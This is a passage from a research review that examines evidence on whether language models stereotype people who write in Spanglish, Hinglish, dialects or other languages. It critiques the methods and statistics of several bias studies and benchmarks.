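| Mixing has an effect of its own | 10% | 30% | 20% |

A study that compared only English with Spanglish would find more stereotyping in all three cases, but this result would be good evidence about the effect of mixing itself only in the last case.

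Even then, the model might be reacting to unusual text and not to a cue about ethnicity. Testing prompts that mix German into English in the same places would help distinguish these explanations. If the characters end up in low-paid jobs just as often after the German mixture as after Spanglish, a link between Spanglish and Latinos probably doesn't explain the result.

The style of mixing may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) has models rewrite English questions by replacing words at random, by switching languages wherever it sounds natural, or by switching naturally while keeping the grammar of one chosen language. A stereotype study could use the same methods. If random Spanish words change a model's stories as much as natural Spanglish does, the model isn't responding specifically to the way bilingual people write.

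Natural mixing also has no single correct form. *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?* (Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice that Hinglish speakers often make between a Hindi verb and an English verb followed by "karna" ("to do"). "To study", for example, can be "padhna" or "study karna". Both are grammatical, and linguists can't fully explain why speakers choose one or the other. A study should therefore use several mixed versions of each prompt, since a result from one version may depend on that choice.

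For Hinglish, the script matters too. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested Aya Expanse 8B on the same mixed questions with the Hindi written in Devanagari and in Latin letters. The questions remained anchored to one of their two languages in both scripts, but the strength of the anchoring depended on the script. A study that compares English, Hindi in Devanagari and Hinglish in Latin letters therefore changes the script along with the language. Adding Hindi in Latin letters would separate the two effects.

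### The language of the reply

Mixing languages in a prompt may also change the language of the reply. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen 3.5, on mixed Korean-English questions, each asked after a conversation that showed how well the user knew each language. The replies mostly followed the grammar of the question and took little account of the user. When a question had Korean grammar, EXAONE usually replied in Korean with some English words. Only 2% of its replies to English speakers with limited Korean had mainly English grammar, although the researchers considered that suitable for these users. LG has since released a newer version of EXAONE.

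The researchers wrote prompts to generate these conversations, so real users might reveal more, or less, about themselves. Their standard for a suitable reply is also debatable. When 25 Korean-English bilinguals picked the replies that suited each user, 71% of their choices met the researchers' standard.

Models have differed in whether they mix languages in their replies. The blog post *ChatGPT understands but largely does not generate Spanglish* describes an informal test in which one of the earliest versions of ChatGPT understood Spanglish but mostly did not write it.

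The language of the replies matters for Ducel's results because tools that classify tone or label parts of speech tend to do worse on mixed text. If Spanglish prompts get Spanglish replies and English prompts get English ones, the tools will make more mistakes on the Spanglish replies, and those mistakes may look like an effect of the prompt. The abstract doesn't say what language the replies were in. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding "Answer in English" to every prompt, and Oh and colleagues found that models almost always follow this kind of instruction. But few real users would add it, so it makes sense to run the study both with and without it.

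Jang's results are also some evidence against the idea that a model forms a picture of the user and writes accordingly. Both models had clues about the user's background from the whole conversation, but they mostly followed the wording of the last message. In stories, too, the Spanish words themselves may lead to certain jobs and names. However, choosing a language is a different task from inventing a character, and both models are small.

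### A Hinglish benchmark with conflicting results

*Safety Alignment Illusion* offers a second comparison of mixed and unmixed prompts. Its benchmark, INCLUDE, has 2,604 prompts split equally among six prompt languages. They cover stereotypes about caste, religion, region, income and spoken language, as well as combinations of these. The benchmark measures the models' loss on given words rather than having them write stories. In one item, a sentence refers to a Sikh man's "___ nature regarding trivial matters", and the score is the difference in loss between "compromising" and the stereotyped "quarrelsome".

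Averaged over six open models, the scores were:

| Prompt language | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Hinglish | 1.30 |
| Tamil | 1.38 |
| Marathi | 1.39 |
| English | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.41 |
| Bengali | 1.46 |

By this measure, Hinglish prompts produced the least bias. But the paper also uses paired tests to compare the languages prompt by prompt, and concludes from them that English produced significantly less bias than each of the other five, including Hinglish. So the abstract says English had the lowest bias in the open models, although Hinglish, Tamil and Marathi had lower averages.

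Clipping may explain the contradiction. The averages count every negative score as zero, while the paper describes the data behind its statistical tests as raw scores, and the sample it prints includes negative ones. Take two prompts with invented scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +3 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hinglish | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

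The Hinglish scores may lean towards the stereotypes more consistently, while clipping may make English look more stereotyped because its scores are more spread out. If so, the paired result is more trustworthy, and Hinglish prompts did produce slightly more stereotyped preferences than English ones. The paper doesn't give the averages without clipping, which would show whether this explanation is right.

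The effect of language was small. Kendall's W, which measures how consistently the languages rank in the same order, was 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests found no significant difference between Hinglish and the other Indian languages, but that isn't evidence that they are equally biased, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that Hinglish inherits their full bias.

Comparing average scores across languages is also risky because the loss is averaged over the pieces into which a model splits the text, and many models split Indian scripts into far more pieces than Latin letters. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped ending by a total of 6 units of log-probability in each of two languages. If each ending has three pieces in one language and twelve in the other, the scores are 2 and 0.5. Hinglish in Latin letters and Hindi in Devanagari may therefore get different scores from equally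 strong preferences.

The models are also a poor guide to today's chatbots. They include TinyLlama, which has about 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with about a third as many. The other four come from the Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma families, all of which have newer versions. The paper attributes the lower English bias to alignment training focused on English, but GPT-2 had no alignment training. Checking whether GPT-2's own results show the same gap would be a simple test of that explanation.

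INCLUDE also covers four closed models: Voyage 3.5, Voyage 3 Large, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-multilingual-v3.0. These models turn a word or passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. The bias score is how much closer a group's name is to a stereotyped word than to an anti-stereotyped one. English had the highest scores, but after correction for multiple comparisons it differed significantly only from Bengali, so the results show no reliable difference between English and Hinglish. A bias of this kind could affect which documents a search returns, but these models don't write text, so the scores aren't evidence about what ChatGPT or Claude writes after a Hinglish prompt.

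### Misunderstanding or stereotyping?

A model may also write something different because it misread the prompt. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested how well eight open models understand mixed text. They took questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace nouns in the English questions with Arabic, French, German or Chinese ones. They also put English nouns into questions in those four languages. For English and Arabic, four of the models gave these shares of correct answers:

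| Model | All Arabic | Arabic with English nouns | English with Arabic nouns | All English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 37% | 45% | 47% | 54% |
| Qwen 3B | 40% | 48% | 49% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 48% | 47% | 57% |
| ALLaM 7B | 51% | 52% | 55% | 58% |

Mixed questions were harder than English ones but easier than Arabic ones. ALLaM, which was built for Arabic, gained the least from English nouns. Larger models did better overall and tended to drop less from their English scores. Llama 70B fell from 70% to 66% or 67% with foreign nouns, while Llama 8B fell from 59% to 48% with Arabic nouns.

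Mohamed and colleagues found that replacing about a fifth of the words at random did roughly as much damage as replacing nouns. They had expected random switches to do more damage than grammatical ones. Newer models have since replaced all eight models in the study, which didn't include Hindi or Spanish.

If losses for Spanglish and Hinglish are similar, misunderstanding probably explains only a small part of Ducel's 50%, since a model that answers three or four fewer questions correctly out of a hundred hasn't misread half of its prompts. But even a few misreadings could affect the harm figure, because they can lead to stereotypes. Suppose someone writes "Meri behen CA hai, write a short bio for her", where the Hindi means "My sister is a chartered accountant". If the model misses "CA", it has to give her some other occupation, and it may make her a housewife because that is the most likely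 detail for an Indian woman in its training data. The bio would be stereotyped, but the model wouldn't have needed to guess her occupation if it had understood the sentence.

One way to separate the two causes is to ask the model to translate each mixed prompt into English, then give it that translation in a new conversation. If the translation leaves out that the woman is an accountant, misunderstanding is the obvious cause. Misunderstanding is unlikely if the translation includes her profession and the bio describes a housewife only when the prompt is in Hinglish.

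Tasks with no social content, such as programming, provide another check on whether a model understands mixed-language prompts. *CodeMixBench* (2025) tests models on programming tasks with instructions in Hinglish, Spanglish, and English mixed with Chinese in Latin letters. If a model programs equally well from English and Spanglish instructions but writes different stories when prompted in each, poor comprehension is probably not the reason.

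Each INCLUDE item has a third, meaningless ending, such as "sleep" for the Sikh man, which can serve as a comprehension check. A model that assigns "sleep" a higher probability than both real endings has probably not understood the sentence, but the bias score doesn't use this ending. Dropping the items where the meaningless ending ranks first, or reporting how many there are in each language, would show whether poor comprehension affects the Hinglish score.

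These controls would require a manageable number of stories. A researcher needs about 1,800 independent stories per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in stereotyped stories from 10% to 13%. Five conditions (English, reworded English, Spanish, Spanglish and English mixed with German) would take about 9,000 stories per model, fewer than the average of 28,000 pairs per model that Ducel's team generated across the two language mixtures. The stories would have to come from many different prompts, because those written from the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

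## Do models judge people by the way they write?

Language models have linked people who write in African American English or a German dialect to worse traits and less prestigious jobs than people who write the same thing in the standard variety. This evidence is better controlled than the evidence on mixed prompts, but it applies only partly to Spanglish and Hinglish. It is also less settled than it looks, because different ways of signalling the same ethnic group often lead to opposite conclusions about bias.

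### The matched-guise method

Linguists have used the matched-guise method since 1960 to study attitudes to languages and dialects. Listeners hear the same message in two varieties, ideally recorded by one speaker fluent in both, and rate the speaker on traits such as intelligence or honesty. Since the message and the voice stay the same, a difference in the ratings reflects the listeners' attitudes to the varieties. In a similar experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English.

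Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the method to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English version of each. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and measured how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective is

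score = average of log [P(adjective | dialect text) ÷ P(adjective | standard text)]

In an invented example, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.2% after the standard version. The ratio is 2, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.69. A score of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference to the word's probability.

People who write in a dialect may also write about different topics than other people do, and matched texts leave out that difference. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also ran the test on unmatched tweets and found similar results overall.

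### African American English

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the study is now mainly a starting point. GPT-4 linked writers of African American English most strongly to "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it explicitly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

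Alignment training seems to have improved only what models say about African Americans when the group is named. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3, which had no such training. The two models' associations with African American English did not differ significantly.

The paper also claims that these associations are more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that experiments have recorded in people. That comparison is weak because the people in those experiments, which date from 1933 to 2012, described African Americans as a named group, while the models responded to texts in dialect. People might also have judged the texts more harshly than the named group.

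The models' decisions followed a similar pattern. When matching writers to jobs, the models most associated African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least associated it with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No real court would decide this way, so these percentages are of little use for understanding actual trials. But dialect has no bearing on guilt, so a fair model would have produced the same rates for both dialects.

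*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs. All three models now have successors. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated the tweets one at a time, the standard versions scored higher on nearly every positive trait and lower on the negative ones. The gap for being articulate was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while the gap for determination was negligible. Most gaps grew when both versions were in the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3's grew by 52% on average.

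Some of this may be a reaction to the text rather than its writer. The prompts asked about the content of each tweet, and the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which a reader might apply to any informal spelling. Gaps for traits like intelligence are harder to explain this way. In the side-by-side comparison, dialect was the only difference on which a model could base different ratings. That result is relevant to employers who use a model to rank applicants, although real applicants don't submit two versions of the same message.

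### German dialects and jobs

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, extended this work to seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in these varieties, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations. They then showed ten models a dialect passage and its translation, attributing one to "Writer A" and the other to "Writer B". The models were GPT-5 Mini, a German model called Leo-HessianAI 70B, and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse. Most of these model families have newer versions.

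In one task, a version of the word association test, the model assigned adjectives to the two writers. In the other, it made a decision about them. In one scenario, the writers were job seekers at a career fair with one stall hiring psychiatrists and another hiring farmworkers. The model wrote a short profile of each person and then recommended who should go to which stall. The score ran from −1, if the dialect writer always got the job that needed more education, to 1, if the dialect writer always got the one that needed less.

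GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the job decisions, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education more than 95% of the time. Across all the models and traits, 117 of 120 decision scores differed significantly from zero. In decisions based on the passages, larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family wherever the difference was statistically significant.

These scores exaggerate how often a model would reject someone for writing in dialect. The model had to send one writer to each stall, and the passages gave it little information besides the language, so a slight tendency could decide nearly every case. An employer who gave the model two full CVs might see a much smaller effect.

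Bui and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that the models treat dialect as badly spelled German. They made a noisy version of each standard German passage by giving every word a 50% chance of a random change, such as a missing letter or a substituted word. In the association task, all the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the noisy text on every trait except friendliness.

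The two tasks gave opposite results for friendliness, a trait Germans tend to associate with dialect speakers. In the adjective task, the models more often called the dialect writer unfriendly, but in the decision task they treated that writer as the friendlier one. So a model's word associations don't always predict its choices.

Simulated job interviews are closer to actual hiring than tests that present the same content in different wording. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o gave anonymised transcripts of simulated interviews with Indian participants lower scores on all four measures than those with British participants. Because the two groups gave different answers, the gap could come from what they said as well as how they said it.

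### Naming a group or naming its language

Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 was far more positive when a prompt named African Americans than when it contained text in their dialect. Bui and colleagues found the reverse for German dialects. In 52 of 60 comparisons of decisions, the models behaved significantly differently when the prompt only stated that someone "writes in Alemannic German dialect" than when it included a passage in the dialect, and in 88% of those cases naming the dialect produced more bias.

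Bui's and Kondapally's teams, which both later tested labels, present this as a contradiction of Hofmann's work, but their prompts named a way of writing, while Hofmann's named an ethnic group. Developers have trained models not to insult African Americans, but they may have given much less thought to insults about people described as writing in Alemannic or African American English.

Naming the dialect also had a less uniform effect than Kondapally and colleagues' abstract suggests. It increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model when both tweets were in one prompt, but it made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased when the models rated tweets one at a time.

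### Straattaal, a Dutch variety with words from migrants' languages

Straattaal ("street language") is closer to code-switching than the varieties above. Young people in multicultural cities developed this way of speaking Dutch, which uses many words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Papiamento, Moroccan languages and English. For example, "doekoe" ("money") comes from Sranan. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, compared what people and models associate with Straattaal.

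In a timed association test, the 83 human participants were faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names like Mohamed and Samira than when they shared one with names like Martijn and Laura. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2. On 100-point sliders, participants also placed Straattaal 45 points closer to "with migration background" than standard Dutch and rated it 44 points more negatively.

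Seven models did the word association test, assigning 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents to one of two names, and then filled in the same sliders:

| | Word test (−1 to 1) | Migration background (points) | More negative rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
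| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

The word test and the middle column measure whether a model connects Straattaal with migrants. The last column measures whether it rates Straattaal worse than standard Dutch. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the strongest connection in the word test but did not rate Straattaal significantly worse than standard Dutch. A model can associate a variety with the people who tend to use it without rating it negatively. It needs some of this information to help a Dutch teacher understand pupils' slang, but using it to guess something about a particular writer is a problem.

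The numbers in the last column are small partly because they average over three kinds of prompt, one of which told the model to answer as a user of Straattaal. In that role, the models rated Straattaal above standard Dutch. Oldenhof and colleagues' comparisons between the roles imply a gap of roughly 25 points when the prompt assigned no role, which is still well below the human figure of 44.

The word-test scores need a similar adjustment. They combine results from prompts that named the language varieties and ethnic categories with results from prompts that didn't, and naming them raised scores by about 0.36. The average over the seven models is 0.55, so it was probably nearer 0.4 without the labels and 0.7 with them. The models also answered with little or no reasoning, which Apsel and Jones found can raise scores on this kind of test. Several of the seven, including GPT-5.1 and Claude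 4.5 Sonnet, have already been replaced by newer models.

The abstract reports stronger associations in larger and newer models, but the evidence on size is weak. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B, and the results show no consistent pattern by size. How familiar a model is with the words may explain more than its size does. Qwen3 30B scored close to zero, possibly because it associates Straattaal words with very little.

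Oldenhof and colleagues also doubt that the word test reveals a hidden attitude, although it is usually described as a test of "implicit" bias. They gave it to 40 people, who scored 0.84 on average. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participant assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. Presumably these people noticed how the words differed and sorted them on purpose. A high score from a model may likewise show only that the model can distinguish the two kinds of word and has learned the stereotype.

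### When the writer is the user

The tests so far ask a model about a third person, but people who use a chatbot may care more about how it treats them. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to informal messages in standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties of English, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies. Raters found replies to the other eight varieties 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than replies to the two standard varieties. They rated replies to Indian English as especially stereotyping and demeaning, but replies to African American English as no more stereotyping than those to standard English.

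The Indian and Nigerian messages were personal letters, the Singaporean ones were text messages and the standard ones were Reddit posts, and each group of raters judged only its own variety. Differences in topic or in the raters' standards could therefore explain part of the gap. The study's advantage is that people who use each variety judged whole replies and noticed things that a list of adjectives would miss. One Singaporean described the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply as slightly cringeworthy.

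That reply came from a version of the test that told the model to match the writer's style. This instruction raised GPT-3.5's stereotyping ratings by 9%, and GPT-4's imitations were rated 18% worse for stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was larger for standard English (39%) than for the other varieties (14%), so GPT-4 narrowed the gap between them only by stereotyping everyone more. OpenAI replaced both models long ago, but if the pattern persists, a chatbot that answers Spanglish with its own attempt at Spanglish could do more harm than one that answers in plain English or Spanish.

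Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real chat histories to test whether a user's writing changes a model's answers. They took 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people who had stated their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics, and placed each conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politics and salaries. Each question was always worded the same way, and its right answer didn't depend on who asked it. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which newer models have since succeeded.

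The answers depended on the conversation. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications, and both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. But the differences didn't always put the same groups at a disadvantage. Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and both models were more likely to advise users from most non-white groups to see a doctor than white users. The largest average salary gap was just over $400, a small fraction of a typical American salary.

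In some subjects, the models changed their answers significantly for Black users or for women on more than half of the questions. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The title also claims more than the study shows. Some users may have mentioned their identity in the conversation, and users from different groups may have discussed different topics. Either could change the answers even if "the way you talk" had no effect.

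Topics alone can affect what a model assumes about a user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote artificial conversations in which users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. They trained a simple classifier to detect the models' assumptions about the user from their internal activity. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three small models that now have successors, all made guesses about gender and race. In some conversations, a user introduced himself as a man and then asked about clothing design, and the classifier indicated that the model had taken him for a woman. Because the writing style was the same throughout, the study shows that models infer identity from topics but doesn't show whether they infer it from dialect.

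### Different cues, different conclusions

If models formed a stable idea of a user's race and acted on it, a typically Black name, a message in African American English and a note saying "User is a Black male" should all change the answers in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, comparing the effects of names, dialect, chat histories and explicit labels. The prompts, drawing on Kearney and colleagues' questions, asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B for medical, legal and salary advice.

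In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue suggested that Black users got higher salaries or more "yes" answers than white users, while another suggested the opposite. Relying on a single cue would have given a different direction for the racial gap than the majority of cues 32% of the time.

Dialect affected models' answers differently from the other cues. The researchers measured how each cue changed a model's answer to each question, then correlated these changes between cues. The changes from names and from explicit labels had a correlation of 0.84, while those from dialect had an average correlation of 0.49 with the other cues.

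With up to a million prompts for each cue and subject, even tiny gaps are statistically significant, so some of the reversals matter little in practice. Names and chat histories produced almost no racial gap in most cases. The dialect comparison also differs in design from the rest because it compares African American English with standard English, which is not a specifically white way of writing. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a dialect test as a general measure of racial bias.

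The researchers also asked the models to guess each user's race. Llama identified writers of African American English messages as Black in 14.5% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 9.7%, and OLMo in none. Yet OLMo's answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did, so it must have been responding to something else in the wording. One candidate is reading level, a measure based on the length of words and sentences, which helped predict the answers for every model and subject.

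Formality may have a similar effect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 27B slightly favoured a loan application written formally over the same application written casually, with identical income and credit score. The user loses out whether the model is reacting to race or to informality, but the remedy may differ, because training a model to ignore race won't help if it is reacting to short, informal sentences.

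### What this implies for Spanglish and Hinglish

None of these studies tested Spanglish or Hinglish. Together they make it plausible that mixing languages in a message would change how a model judges the writer, since even small differences in wording have changed models' judgments, and not only because the models mistook those differences for errors. The studies aren't enough to predict how large the change would be or whether it would be negative.

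The Straattaal result is the closest comparison to code-switched text, because the words come partly from migrants' languages. But the models in that study sorted single words, and Straattaal words are slang with a reputation of their own, whereas "mi hermana" in a Spanglish message is ordinary Spanish. The seven varieties in the German study include two kinds of Frisian, which linguists usually class as separate languages, and the models treated their writers much like the others. This suggests the bias isn't limited to dialects, though none of the passages mixed languages.

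A second language can also count in someone's favour. In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a model rejected a résumé for a job at Meta, then approved it after the researchers added "Fluent in Spanish" and some translation experience. A Spanglish message shows the same skill, but in a form that many people regard as careless. The dialect studies don't show whether a model would respond more to the skill or to the form.

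The matched-guise method could answer this directly, since its inventors designed it for languages as well as dialects. A researcher could show a model a message such as "Llego tarde because the bus broke down" and its English equivalent, and ask it to suggest a job for each writer. Adding English messages labelled "written by a Latina" and "written by someone who often uses Spanglish" would help distinguish between the model's treatment of the ethnic group, of Spanglish as a named way of writing, and of the mixed text itself. Asking the model in a new conversation to guess each writer's background would help show whether ethnicity plays a part in the result.

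## What changes when the whole prompt is in another language?

A prompt written entirely in Spanish or Hindi shows the effect of changing the language without mixing languages. The change clearly affects which stereotypes a model writes and which groups they concern, but its effect on the total amount of stereotyping is much less clear. Models aren't reliably least biased when prompted in English, or more biased when prompted in languages with little training text.

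### Stories in ten languages

The most detailed evidence comes from *StereoTales*, a collection of about 650,000 stories written by 23 models. Le Jeune and colleagues, at the company Giskard AI and the École Normale Supérieure, released it in May 2026. The prompts are in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and native speakers translated them by hand.

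Each prompt asked for a story of about 200 words that put a main character with one given attribute in one of 36 situations, such as an immigrant playing chess. There were 79 attribute values, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories per language. In the main analysis, the researchers kept the pairs of attributes that passed their significance tests and had a lift of at least 2.

The number of harmful associations ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and each model also produced about 200 that the raters did not consider harmful. The 23 models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released newer models, but greater general ability may not do much to reduce harmful associations. Large models did no better than small ones, and the models that users rank higher in blind comparisons produced slightly more harmful associations.

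The prompt probably raises these numbers by requiring details such as the character's education, religion, housing and immigration status, each of which gives the model another chance to stereotype. Few people who ask a chatbot for a story would request such details.

### Which stereotypes appear in which language?

Some harmful associations, such as linking women with administrative support jobs, appeared in all ten languages, but others varied by language. English stories often portrayed Latin American immigrants as having little education. French, Italian and Dutch stories shared a stereotype about immigrants. Stories linked living in the countryside with being unable to read almost only in languages that the models associated with developing countries.

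Le Jeune and colleagues found that roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two languages, and they conclude that models adopt the stereotypes of the culture associated with a language. That is plausible, but the figure overstates how local the stereotypes are. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, so the tests will have missed many real associations. If every association were equally strong in all ten languages, and the test had a 20% chance of detecting it in each, 64% of the associations detected at all would still appear in at most two languages.

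Missed associations can't explain everything, though, because they wouldn't make the results for neighbouring countries resemble each other. The harmful associations in French, Italian and Dutch overlapped so much that the three languages formed a group in 81% of 1,000 random resamplings of the data. Dutch isn't a Romance language, so the similarity is more likely to come from shared culture than from related grammar. Spanish and Portuguese formed a pair in 40% of the resamplings, so the evidence for that grouping is weaker.

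The prompt language also changed the characters' origins. Among characters whose origin the story revealed, 84% in Hindi stories were South Asian. In Spanish stories, 67% were from Latin America and only 9% from Europe, so a user in Madrid would mostly get Latin American characters.

English stories had slightly more Latin American characters (37%) than North American ones (33%). The researchers suggest that alignment training may have made models include more Latin Americans. Another possibility is that English stories mention a character's origin mainly when it is foreign. If a story doesn't say that a character is from Ohio, the models that extracted the attributes would record the origin as unknown.

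### Do models treat local minorities worse?

If models adopt the prejudices of a language's speakers, they should write fewer harmful things about the majority in that language and more about its minorities. Le Jeune and colleagues tested both predictions. Before running the tests, they listed a majority origin and religion for each language, along with minorities such as Latin Americans for English and North Africans for French. For each model, they then calculated

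change = harmful associations about the group in this language − average number in the comparison languages

The comparison leaves out languages in which the group has the same status. Seven of the 26 tests on minorities with enough data showed a significant increase:

| Prompt language | Minority | Median change per model |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin Americans | +2.56 |
| French | Sub-Saharan Africans | +1.67 |
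| Italian | Sub-Saharan Africans | +1.67 |
| Chinese | South-East Asians | +0.88 |
| English | South Asians | +0.79 |
| Dutch | Middle Easterners | +0.75 |
| French | Jewish people | +0.57 |

The result for Latin Americans in English is the most convincing, since only one of the 23 models showed the opposite effect. But 15 of the 26 tests found no significant change, and four found a decrease. Harmful associations about Muslims did not rise significantly in any of the eight languages for which they were listed as a minority. The abstract's claim that models amplify bias against locally important minorities is therefore true of some groups but unproven for most.

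Part of the increase may also come from how often a group appears, because the tests detect an association more easily when there are more characters to count. In French stories, 10% of the characters with a known origin came from sub-Saharan Africa, compared with less than 4% in every other language.

The prediction about majorities held less often, in four of 14 tests: for Latin Americans in Portuguese, South Asians and Hindus in Hindi, and non-religious people in Chinese. The change was not significant in three tests. Harmful associations increased in the other seven, which all concerned Christians in languages spoken mainly by Christians.

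The researchers have a good explanation for this. In English stories, 78% of the Christian characters had low incomes, 46% came from Latin America and 42% worked in trades or manual labour. The harmful associations were mostly about poor schooling and illiteracy and had little to do with religion. So the word "Christian" seems to have prompted stories about working-class immigrants, and stereotypes about those immigrants were then counted as stereotypes about Christians. The same effect accounts for three of the four decreases among minorities, those for Christians in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, because those tests compare the same two sets of languages in the opposite direction.

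The fourth decrease, for Muslims in Spanish, comes from an odd comparison. The researchers' lists let them compare Spanish only with Portuguese and Arabic, and 19 models produced harmful associations about Muslims in Portuguese. The researchers kept the lists because they had fixed them in advance, but they report that treating Muslims as a minority in Portuguese too would remove the effect.

### Comparing the totals

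The number of different harmful associations varied only moderately between languages. Italian had 171, Dutch 170, Arabic 157 and English 150. (These counts pool all the models and use no lift threshold, so they aren't comparable with the 20 to 45 per model.)

Le Jeune and colleagues tested the common worry that models behave worse in languages with less training text. They compared each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with its number of harmful associations. The correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they counted an association once for every model that produced it, the correlation was 0.56. Languages with more text therefore tended to have somewhat more harmful associations, but this could also be chance (p = 0.10). Ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

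The UK panel makes these totals harder to compare, because the raters would probably recognise an insult to immigrants in Western Europe more readily than one that matters mainly in India or Ukraine. The list of attributes also omits caste, so a model could make every low-caste character in its Hindi stories a cleaner and the stereotype would not appear in the results. The counts for Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian are therefore more likely to be too low than those for English or Dutch.

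### Debates that require a stereotyped group

Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) included languages with much less training text in *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*. Their benchmark, DebateBias-8K, has 1,200 prompts in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. They ran all 8,400 prompts three times on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 70B, all of which newer models have since replaced.

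Each prompt asks for a debate between a "modern-region expert" and a "stereotyped-region expert" about women's rights, terrorism, religion or economic "backwardness". The model must give each role to one of five groups: Western, Arab, South Asian, Indian or African. In English debates about terrorism, the four models gave Arabs the stereotyped role between 89% and 99.5% of the time. Choosing at random would give each group that role about 20% of the time.

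These percentages measure which group a model picks when it has to pick one, not how often it would stereotype anyone without being asked to. A model that can identify stereotypes but doesn't tend to repeat them could give the same answers as one that does. Saeed and colleagues argue that the models went further by writing detailed and demeaning arguments for the group they chose, but the prompts asked for an expert who would defend, for example, restrictions on women's dress. The researchers suggest repeating the test with neutral labels such as "Expert A", which would be much more informative.

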